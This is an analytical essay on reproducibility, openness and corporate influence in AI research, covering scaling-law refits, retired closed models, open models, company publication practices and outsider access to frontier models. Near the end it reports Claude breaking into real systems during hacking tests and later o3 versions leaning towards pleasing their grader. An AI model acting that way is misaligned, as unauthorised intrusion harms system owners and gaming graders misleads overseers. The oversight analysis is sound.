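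The second cause was rounding. The paper gave β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, this small change makes the formula's third term about 13% too large. Epoch AI found the more precise value in comments that DeepMind's team had left in the paper's public source file.

Early stopping also made the results look far too certain. DeepMind reported that the exponent lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a range too narrow to include the 0.456 implied by the paper's own unrounded values. Epoch AI's range, based on 240 runs, was about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a range as narrow as DeepMind's would need 2,500 times as many, or 600,000, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

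None of this overturned DeepMind's main advice, but other researchers had used the faulty values in theories of why scaling laws exist and in calculations of how to divide compute between training and running a model. The errors stayed in the literature for two years, and outsiders could find them only because DeepMind had published a chart in a convenient format. With the original data, they could have tested the fit in an afternoon.

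In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) calculated the size of each of the 50 models in DeepMind's table from its listed design. None of the sizes they calculated with a standard formula matched those DeepMind had reported, and the differences were as large as 15.2%. A modified formula matched 44 of the 50, but the reason for the modification is unclear. The team reran the fit with each set of sizes, using code Epoch AI had released, and still got a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

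The result holds because the percentage differences are fairly even. If every model size is wrong by the same percentage, the curve shifts but its slope stays the same. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model would affect the result more, since it changes small models proportionally more than large ones and so changes the slope.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer.

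### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. OpenAI had used one long schedule for lowering it in every run, so shorter runs ended while the rate was still high. The DeepMind team argued that this made training on less text look worse than it was.

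Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that this was a minor cause. They imitated OpenAI's set-up, changed it in stages, and measured the exponent for model size after each stage. These are their results on a public dataset called RefinedWeb:

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's original result, before a correction | 0.88 |
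| Imitation of OpenAI's set-up | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Instead keeping the rate constant, and tuning the training settings to each model's size | 0.50 |
| DeepMind's result | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal calculations into a prediction for every possible token. Leaving this layer out of the count understates compute by about 10% for the larger models in the experiment and about 90% for the smallest, which tilts the curve as Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

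The warm-up is the opening phase of a training run, when the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI spread it over about 1.6 billion tokens for models of every size. Small models would ideally have finished training before the warm-up ended, so they needed extra text to get past it. As a result, the best model size at low compute looked smaller than it was, and the best size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

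The tuning in the last stage mainly concerned the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each change to its weights. OpenAI's batches held about 524,000 tokens, so the small models got only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues knew about this problem and corrected for it afterwards by calculation, which lowered their figure from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues applied the same correction to their own runs and got 0.72.

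DeepMind was therefore right about how to train models but mostly wrong about why OpenAI had reached a different answer. Matching the learning rate to each run's length moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final set-up reached 0.50 without lowering the rate. Lowering the rate did reduce the loss, so developers still have good reason to do it.

The sizes of the individual steps need some caution because they may depend on the order in which the team made the changes. The work is also a replication rather than a reproduction, because OpenAI had not released its training text. The team instead used two public datasets, one of which resembles OpenAI's. Reassuringly, the other dataset gave similar results, with the exponent falling from 0.86 to 0.52.

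The team came from Tel Aviv University, the University of Washington and two German research groups, and used more than 900 training runs. The models were small, with at most 901 million parameters. The team compared them at compute budgets of up to about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which one of Isambard-AI's chips could supply in less than a day. Universities evidently have enough compute to settle some important questions about scaling, but not to confirm that the same trend continues to 10^26 FLOP, nearly four million times the team's largest budget.

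### Do scaling papers give enough detail?

Many scaling papers leave out the details that explained the disagreement. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, covering images, speech and games as well as text. Fifteen did not properly define the variables in their formulas, including how they counted parameters or compute, and 23 did not describe how they fitted the curve. Only 19 came with analysis code, and 17 with the models' scores or checkpoints, which others would need to refit the formula. Neither the OpenAI paper nor the DeepMind paper had any of these.

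Li and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by training their own models and fitting the formula in many different ways. The recommended ratio of text to parameters changed considerably when they left out the largest models or trained all the models at a single learning rate. When they started the optimiser from DeepMind's published values, using the data Epoch AI had recovered, it finished with almost the same values, even though a wider search found a better fit. A researcher who began with the published values could therefore have mistaken the result for a successful reproduction.

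Li and colleagues got stranger results with OpenAI's formula, which has a slightly different form from DeepMind's. Whatever they tried, the fit implied that the best amount of training data was a single token. They think missing details in the OpenAI paper may be part of the reason.

The survey doesn't show whether academic papers did better, because it lists the papers' domains and what they released but not their authors' affiliations. Individual papers give conflicting evidence. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, which DeepMind published in the same year as the Chinchilla paper and with several of the same authors, came with analysis code and scores. The survey lists no released materials for a 2021 paper by Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford. Someone could look up the affiliations, but many papers would have both academic and corporate authors, and with only 51 papers, a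 moderate difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

The survey's counts are also slightly uncertain. It lists no checkpoints for the paper by Porian and colleagues, although that paper links to them. One passage gives the total as 42 papers instead of 51.

These examples include only papers that someone chose to publish. Outsiders could correct the Chinchilla paper because it disclosed the formula, the model sizes and a chart of the results. A company that keeps its current scaling laws private may be making similar mistakes that outsiders cannot point out.

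### Experiments that depend on closed models

Academics also have trouble repeating one another's work when the experiments use a company's model. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) found that 20,575 (27.8%) of 74,029 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2026 used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Among papers published since the start of 2023, the share was 47.8%. OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of the papers that used a closed model.

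Companies retire old models because keeping them available costs money. They usually announce this in advance, at which point the model is "deprecated", and later shut it down. By June 2026 this had affected most of the papers:

| Papers using a closed model from the three companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,575 | 100% |
| At least one of the models was deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
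| At least one had been shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| All of them had been shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

After a company shuts down a model, outside researchers can repeat an experiment only on a different model. Suppose a paper reports that GPT-4 sorted 80% of a set of news articles correctly, and a newer model sorts only 70% correctly. The original result may have been wrong, or the two models may differ.

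A change to a model that stays online can be harder to notice. A name such as "GPT-4" may refer to a series of versions, and the company can switch users from one to the next. Most providers offer snapshots, dated versions that are supposed to stay the same, but Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of the mentions specified one. OpenAI promises that its snapshots are stable, but outsiders have little means of confirming this. Some researchers also use a model through another company's platform, which may use different settings or supply a different model.

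Access can end for other reasons too. Filters meant to prevent misuse may block legitimate questions in biology or chemistry. In 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model.

Papers in the affected third can still be useful. A paper counts as affected even if a retired model was only one of five comparisons, and its main finding may not depend on that model. Some papers also describe a particular model at a particular time, and that description remains useful after the model is retired. Dong and colleagues treat their results as lower bounds because they could not match many vague model names to a version. But when a paper gave only a family name, they used the family's official retirement date, which could also count some papers as affected too early. They extracted the names with an AI model that was 94.6% accurate in a hand-checked sample.

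Researchers themselves cause many of the failures. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, looked at 85 studies from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. When the team tried to use the material, it found 13 of the 18 unsuitable because something was missing or did not work. It ran the other five, reproducing two partly and none fully.

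Dong and colleagues say that Angermeir and colleagues failed to reproduce any of 85 studies, but Angermeir's team attempted only 18. Of those attempts, 13 ended before the behaviour of OpenAI's models could affect the result. Open weights would not have helped with those 13, because what they lacked was working code.

Dong and colleagues propose that papers relying on a closed model state its exact version, platform, planned retirement date and cost, and explain how others could check the work after the model is gone. The most useful step authors can take is to save everything the model wrote. In the news example, other researchers could then confirm that 80% of the answers were correct, even if they could never get the model to produce them again.

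Another solution is to use an open-weight model, as many researchers already do. Dong and colleagues found such models in 22,883 papers, slightly more than used closed models. Most of the open-weight models were small, with a typical size of 8 billion parameters, so they can't replace closed models in studies of what the strongest systems can do.

### What fully open models allow

Fully open models also let researchers study how training produced a model's behaviour. Few such models exist, and most come from non-profit groups and public institutions.

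The best known is OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle announced in 2023. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), for example, compares checkpoints, or saved versions, of several OLMo models with up to 32 billion parameters, from before post-training and after each stage of it. Researchers can use these to see whether a habit first appears when a model is trained on worked examples or on people's preferences. The paper also gives each checkpoint's hash, a short code computed from the files, so that readers can confirm they have downloaded the same ones.

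Marin, a project Stanford researchers launched in 2025, also opens its research process. Its members post a description of each experiment before they run it, and the code and results are public during training. Outsiders can therefore learn about failed attempts, which papers often omit.

The Swiss model Apertus shows how much a full release involves. For the latest version, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 collections of code, checkpoints from the stages of training, and a register of every dataset with its version and licence. The team trained the model only on data that anyone can download. However, users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the final models.

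Some groups define "fully open" more strictly than others. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an effort to build an open AI search agent, excludes DR Tulu, a similar system. DR Tulu's makers released their own data and code but built on an open-weight model whose pre-training data is not fully available. The exclusion seems right for reproducibility, because a researcher could repeat DR Tulu's later training but not the pre-training.

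Full openness makes reproduction possible but not cheap. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger one trained on about 17 trillion tokens, including images and sound, which by the usual rule comes to:

6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier for Isambard-AI, repeating this would occupy the whole machine for more than five weeks. The smaller model would take about five days. Almost nobody will retrain either one. Researchers are more likely to search the data, start again from a late checkpoint, or repeat an experiment on a much smaller model.

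The same machine would need about three days to supply the compute used to train Chinchilla. But DeepMind never released Chinchilla's training data, so anyone who tried to reproduce the model would only be making a similar one.

Fully open models are still well behind the frontier. The larger Apertus was trained with about a fourteenth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025, and it has a fortieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models trail open-weight ones, which trail the best closed models. There are exceptions on particular tests. For example, the smaller Apertus followed instructions better than every model the team compared it with, including open-weight models of its class.

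How much this gap matters depends on the research question. A scientist can use OLMo or Apertus to study how models memorise text, or how training data affects what they learn. Both are much less useful for studying abilities that only the strongest systems have.

### Results that anyone can check

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption in computer science. Anyone can verify the result, even though the model is closed.

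The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that gives a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and asks whether some choice of values satisfies them all. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. Researchers knew faster methods, but the hypothesis held that any method must take at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c above zero. OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

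OpenAI released a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A reader has to trust Lean's checking program and confirm that the formal statement means what OpenAI says it means. The reader doesn't have to trust OpenAI, have access to its model or know how the model was trained. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation, for which an internal Claude model found the main algorithm.

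Some results are easy to check even without a formal proof. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. He announced it on social media with links to an online calculator, and other mathematicians confirmed it within a day, as Hammersley (2026) recounts in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*.

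The conjecture is about rules that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, the rule can be reversed near any point. The conjecture was that the rule must then be reversible as a whole, so no two starting points could give the same result.

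Alpöge's rule starts with three numbers, x, y and z. With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, it produces these three:

- u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the starting points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). The rule therefore can't be reversed, and the conjecture is false. A reader can check the two points by hand in a few minutes.

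Outsiders can therefore have more confidence in these results from closed models than in many experiments with open ones, but they still can't reproduce the discoveries. Hammersley points out that only a few researchers, often those who work for the companies, have access to the best models and the computing power to use them fully. Other mathematicians can build on what these models find, but they may not be able to use the same tools on their own problems.

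Most claims about AI can't be checked with a short calculation, including claims that a model is safe, that it answers medical questions correctly 90% of the time, or that a new training method halves its errors. Even in mathematics, a proof shows only that a model succeeded once. To support a claim about how often it succeeds, a company would have to publish how many problems it tried, how many attempts the model made at each, and which ones failed.

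## Does company involvement change what is studied and reported?

If a company publishes its successes but not its failures, readers get a misleading picture even when every published result is correct. Company involvement can also affect which topics people choose to study and which papers other researchers cite. These effects need different kinds of evidence. For example, a count of papers by topic can show how topics have changed, but not whether a company blocked an awkward result.

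### Company researchers cover fewer topics

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the diversity of AI papers on arXiv up to August 2020. The researchers first used an algorithm to sort words that tend to appear in the same abstracts into more than 550 topics.

One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, is high when papers are spread evenly across topics that rarely appear together. For each pair of topics, it multiplies the two shares by the distance between the topics, and then adds up the results, counting each pair in both directions. Suppose that computer vision and language are close together, at a distance of 0.2, while vision and law are 0.9 apart:

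- Half vision and half language gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.
- Half vision and half law gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- 90% vision and 10% law gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.16.

By this measure, diversity rose quickly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017, so the field as a whole had levelled off more than it had narrowed. Klinger and colleagues also point out that some of their measures are based on shares, which may miss growth in the total range of ideas as more people join the field.

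The team then drew random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, and found less diversity in papers with a company author than in the rest. The difference is less clear between individual organisations. Across 188 of them, the team made 18 estimates of how being a company affects diversity. Fifteen were negative, but only five were statistically significant by the usual test. (The results table marks all 18 as at least weakly significant, which can't be right for the smallest.) MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies, which may have influenced them, or leading researchers everywhere may prefer the same popular subjects.

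Companies did relatively more work on language, vision, recommendation systems, online advertising and the efficient use of chips. Universities did more on medical imaging, epidemics, and law and ethics. Yue found a similar shift away from medicine when researchers worked with company teams, which is stronger evidence because it compares work by the same people. Gnewuch and Ruas found only a small difference in what papers cite. In industry-funded papers, 77% of references were to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in papers with none.

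A narrow field is not necessarily a bad one. Klinger and colleagues value diversity because it provides alternatives if the main method fails, and because new ideas often combine old ones. Deep learning itself was a minority interest for decades. But they accept that some diversity may come from researchers sticking to methods they already know. Deep learning has since produced today's language models and the mathematical results described earlier, so the concentration on it looks better justified than it did in 2020. The concern about medicine and law remains, because it is about which uses of AI researchers study.

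### Do companies neglect the risks of their own products?

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, asked whether companies study what happens after they release a model. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these papers as research on safety or reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

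After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up a larger share of company papers (about 17%) than of university papers (12%). But most of the companies' safety work was on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) or testing, both of which the team regards as mainly done before a model is deployed. It estimated that only 15–35% of the testing papers dealt substantially with models in use.

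The team looked for work on risks after deployment by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "sycophancy" (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear). They found the equivalent of 217 university papers (6% of university output) and 67 company papers (4% of company output). They give no matching total for work before deployment, and subtracting these papers from the 1,178 would not produce one, because the search covered all 9,439 papers and many of the matches were not safety research.

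The rates in this table use each group's total output, which was 3,578 papers for universities and 1,527 for companies after dividing the credit.

| Risk or setting | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
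| Influence on users' behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies published proportionately much less than universities on medicine, misinformation and finance. They published about twice as much on factual and coding errors, even though these are embarrassing faults in their own products. The other rows contain too few papers to show a difference. The overall gap is fairly small. If companies had matched the universities' 6%, they would have published about 93 papers on these subjects instead of 67. Both groups published little on them, which is more striking than the gap.

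The keywords are also imprecise. "Financial" would match a paper on predicting share prices, while a paper on people who fall in love with chatbots might contain none of the keywords. The team excluded system cards too, although companies sometimes use them to report tests of how persuasive a model is.

Companies may have neglected these risks, or they may have studied them without publishing. They are well placed to investigate because they have records of what users ask and how models respond, which universities lack. Anthropic, for example, built a tool called Clio to analyse conversations with Claude while protecting users' privacy. In 2025 it reported that people had used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts. Strauss and colleagues object that Clio covers people who use Anthropic's own app but not businesses that build Claude into their products.

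They suggest two reasons for the gap. Companies may hide what they know because they fear lawsuits and competitors. Or their researchers may study something else because they believe, perhaps for good reasons, that the greatest danger comes from powerful models acting on their own. A count of papers can't distinguish between these explanations. But given the records they hold, companies very probably know more about how people use their models than they have published.

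The study also found that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The decline is weak evidence of secrecy, because publications from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington fell too. The team's main database was probably incomplete for 2024, since the number of AI papers on arXiv was growing rapidly at the time.

### Why do company papers get more citations?

Papers with company ties usually get more citations than other papers, however researchers define the tie.

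| Study | Papers with company ties | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues, average | 26 | 14 |
| Strauss and colleagues, average | 78 | 22 |
| Gnewuch and Ruas, median | 86 (industry funding) | 44 (other funding), 10 (no recorded funding) |

None of these gaps measures what a company adds to a paper. Companies hire and fund people who are already successful, they work on popular subjects, and they can choose to publish only their strongest results. A few famous papers can also raise an average. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations in the data from Strauss and colleagues, but that average covers the equivalent of only 64 papers.

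Adjusting for some of these differences reduces the gap. Klinger and colleagues adjusted for a paper's year, subject and number of institutions, and still found that company papers had about twice as many citations. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Among papers from 2015, those by industry-only teams were 74% more likely than those by academic-only teams to be in the top tenth by citations. With adjustment for team size, field, year and the authors' records, industry-only papers from all years had roughly 20% more citations after three years than academic-only papers, and papers by mixed teams had about 39% more.

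The study by Gnewuch and Ruas makes the effect of funding look larger than it is. They report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers, which favours small groups. The h-index is the largest number h for which a group has h papers with at least h citations each. Four papers with 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations have an h-index of 2, or 50% of the group. Adding four more papers with the same citation counts raises the h-index only to 3, or 38% of the group, even though the original papers are cited as often as before. The study had 4,801 industry-funded papers and 25,190 with other funding, so the medians are a fairer comparison.

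Gnewuch and Ruas also write that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. They base this on a correlation of 0.133, but the share of variation is the square of the correlation, which is about 1.8%.

Their title says that industry-funded papers show "greater insularity", but by their own measure these papers were the least insular of three groups: papers with industry funding, with other funding and with none. For each group, they took the share of its references that went to its own papers and subtracted the average share that all three groups gave to those papers. The result was about two percentage points for industry-funded papers and higher for the other two groups.

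Industry-funded papers cited slightly newer work. Their references were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funding and about 5 for unfunded papers. The difference between the two funded groups is about seven weeks. Companies fund a lot of work on language and vision, where methods change quickly, and this alone might explain the difference.

### Are academic papers more original?

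Liang and colleagues found that papers by academic-only teams were more novel but received fewer citations. To measure novelty, they took every pair of journals or conferences that a paper cites and compared how often the pair appears in other papers with how often it would appear by chance. A paper's novelty depends on the rarest tenth of its pairs. One high-scoring paper applied neural networks and Bayesian statistics to chest X-rays.

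In 2020 the median novelty score of academic-only papers was 2.8 times that of industry-only papers. Adjusting for field and for the authors' experience did not remove the academic lead. But the adjustment used only five broad fields, such as vision and robotics. A medical imaging paper and a paper on sorting holiday photographs would both count as vision, though the medical paper would naturally cite a more unusual mix of journals. Universities do more medical work, so some of their lead may just reflect their choice of topics. Field matters a great deal, since the gap in novelty between robotics and language research was about twice the gap between academic-only and industry-only teams.

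Universities were more likely to combine distant ideas, but industry-only papers scored 42% higher than academic-only papers on another measure of originality, called disruption. A paper is "disruptive" if later researchers cite it without also citing the older work it used, which suggests that it has replaced that work as their starting point. Large computing budgets would help companies produce such papers, because a method attracts users once somebody has shown that it works at scale.

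Liang and colleagues conclude that mixed teams resemble industry teams and lack the novelty of academic ones. In their final model, however, the novelty of mixed teams is closer to that of academic teams.

### Company funding and the comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. The Abdallas looked at computer science professors in general and at those who had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI since 2015. Of the 33 in the second group whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a large technology company. When the Abdallas included past jobs and support during graduate study, 32 of the 33 had some tie to one.

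Companies seem to have funded ethics researchers about as often as other AI researchers at these four universities. The study's figure for all AI professors is 48 out of 83, almost identical to the 58% for ethics researchers, so the 58% alone does not show that companies were trying to win over critics.

Tobacco research shows how funding can distort a field without anyone faking a result. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with people who protected public health. The research council they set up paid for a lot of good science, but lawyers often controlled the grants and turned down proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous. They preferred basic cancer research, or studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

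The Abdallas see a similar risk in AI. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at a large technology company. The exception, on AI in finance, had four heads of AI from large banks. People in such positions can influence which questions a field discusses, even if they mean well.

The comparison between technology and tobacco companies fails in several places, some of which the Abdallas point out. Court cases forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that proved their intentions. The Abdallas have no such documents and do not claim that technology companies set out to corrupt research. AI also has large benefits, and its harms are harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. In one respect, AI researchers may depend more on companies than tobacco researchers did, because they often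 need access to a company's systems, whereas a doctor could study smokers without a cigarette maker's permission.

The most important difference between the tobacco and AI cases is in the evidence. Researchers have compared tobacco-funded conferences with independent ones and found the funded ones more biased and of lower quality. The Abdallas counted financial ties but did not test whether funded professors reached more favorable conclusions about AI. Mohamed Abdalla discloses in the paper that he had been an intern at Google, which would count as a tie under the study's wider definition, yet he wrote a fierce criticism of companies like Google.

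The Abdallas say they chose tobacco as a comparison partly to produce a "negative gut reaction", because early readers could not see how funding might influence research. The comparison may have made readers pay attention, but it also encourages them to assume the worst before seeing evidence. The practical proposals don't depend on it. For example, professors could disclose all their funding, and people who study the social effects of a company's technology could decline its money.

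### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, and several colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on the dangers of large language models. They compared the models to parrots because they thought the models put together likely sequences of words without understanding them. They also warned about energy use, biased training text that nobody could fully check, and research effort moving away from cheaper methods. Google, which used language models in its search engine, asked Gebru to withdraw the paper.

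Google's account comes mainly from an email by Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research. According to VentureBeat, Dean wrote that the authors had submitted the paper to a conference before completing Google's internal review. Fortune (2020) reported that he said a group of reviewers had found it "didn't meet our bar for publication" and that it "ignored too much relevant research". Dean also said that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met certain demands, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

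Gebru denied having resigned. She told the Los Angeles Times (*Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*, 2020) that Google wanted her to retract the paper or at least remove Google employees' names from it. She had asked for an explanation and said that without further discussion she would plan to resign after a transition period. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she wanted to agree on a leaving date after her holiday, but Google cut off her email account before she returned.

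Google also objected to an angry email Gebru had sent to a staff mailing list about how the company treated women and minorities. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* made the email public. It is hard to say whether Gebru would have lost her job over the paper alone. But both sides agree that Google asked her to withdraw it, and that request matters more for deciding whether companies interfere with research.

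The paper appeared in 2021 at an Association for Computing Machinery conference, according to Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*. At least its final version evidently met the conference's standard. The Los Angeles Times counted six co-authors, four of them at Google, but the published version lists only four authors in all. Bender did not work for Google, so the company could not stop her from publishing. A paper written entirely by Google employees might never have appeared.

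Dean later apologised for how he had handled Gebru's departure, according to NDTV. *The Grey Hoodie Project* describes leaked documents in which Google gave scientists more general rules about sensitive research, telling them to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff on certain topics. These documents are better evidence of a wider practice than the dispute with Gebru, because they did not depend on one person's relationship with her managers.

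### OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI faced similar accusations in December 2025, when WIRED reported that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings on AI and the economy, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two members of the economic research team had left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September and later joined METR. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

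OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica (2025). A company can reasonably ask its economists to study the benefits of AI as well as the harms. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That favourable result may be sound, and publishing it does not prove that OpenAI held back an unfavourable one.

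The way OpenAI organised its economic research gives some reason for concern. The researchers had belonged to a team under Miles Brundage that studied how ready the world was for advanced AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI broke up that team in October 2024. A year later, the economists worked under the company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Lehane's job includes defending OpenAI's reputation, which gives him a reason to dislike findings that could damage it.

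Brundage made a milder complaint under his own name when he left OpenAI. He wrote that the limits on publishing had "become too much" and that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about because so many people reviewed the company's work. Heavy review can discourage research even if nobody is trying to hide bad news.

The evidence against OpenAI is weaker than the evidence against Google. WIRED relied on four unnamed sources, and the accounts do not identify any paper that OpenAI blocked. Outsiders can read "Stochastic Parrots" and judge Google's objections, but they have no comparable paper to read from OpenAI's economic research.

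### How common is suppression?

These disputes show that managers can try to stop research on a company's main product, and that some researchers leave because of publication limits. They can't show how often either happens. Suppose researchers at two companies each write 1,000 papers in a year, and one company blocks five while the other blocks 50. Because most researchers keep quiet, each company might have only one public dispute, and the two would look the same in news reports.

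Reported cases may understate the problem. Journalists usually hear about a conflict when somebody resigns or leaks a document. They are unlikely to hear about a researcher who quietly drops a paper, and even less likely to hear about a study nobody began because they expected managers to object. Gebru was well known and had a co-author outside Google. A junior employee with neither advantage would find it much harder to resist.

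The cases could also make suppression look more common than it is. Every company rejects some papers because they are weak or reveal trade secrets, and a disappointed author may sincerely see the rejection as censorship. Even the paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses that DeepMind reportedly blocked may have had problems that outsiders don't know about. Companies also publish embarrassing results, such as the finding that later versions of OpenAI's o3 leaned more towards pleasing their grader.

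Companies could provide much better evidence by reporting each year how many papers they reviewed, how many they changed, delayed or blocked, and why. These reports would still leave out research that people never started. An anonymous survey of current and former researchers could cover that too, although people with a grievance might be more likely to reply.

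## How far can outsiders scrutinise frontier models?

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about their products' faults, so the public depends partly on outsiders to find them. Academics, journalists, government institutes and specialist evaluators test frontier models, but how much they can discover and tell the public depends on what the company lets them see and publish.

### What each kind of access lets people check

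| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | Users can't get instructions for a nerve agent | The model itself refuses, rather than a filter around it |
| Research access, such as a version without filters | The model gives little help with a weapon even when nothing blocks it | Staff use the same version inside the company |
| The weights | Further training does not bring a dangerous ability back | The company watches its own use of the model properly |
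| Internal records | The company's monitoring catches dangerous behaviour | The records are complete |
| A place inside the company | The company keeps its safety promises from day to day | Nobody is deliberately hiding something from the evaluator |

Developers of closed models rarely give outsiders the weights, so most outside testing uses the public service or research access. Such testing can show how a model responds to questions, but not how the company itself has used the model.

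In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for 11 months its filters against biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A tester using the public service during that time could have found the filters working normally, and only someone with internal records could have discovered the gap.

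Records also make rare events easier to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about one per 47,000. At that rate, an outsider who ran 1,000 similar tests would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. The true chance was probably lower, because all four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner.

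Anthropic found the fourth incident by accident, when staff collecting transcripts for METR, the evaluation group, noticed a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. An outside review can therefore be useful before the reviewers have read anything, because the company has to look through its own files.

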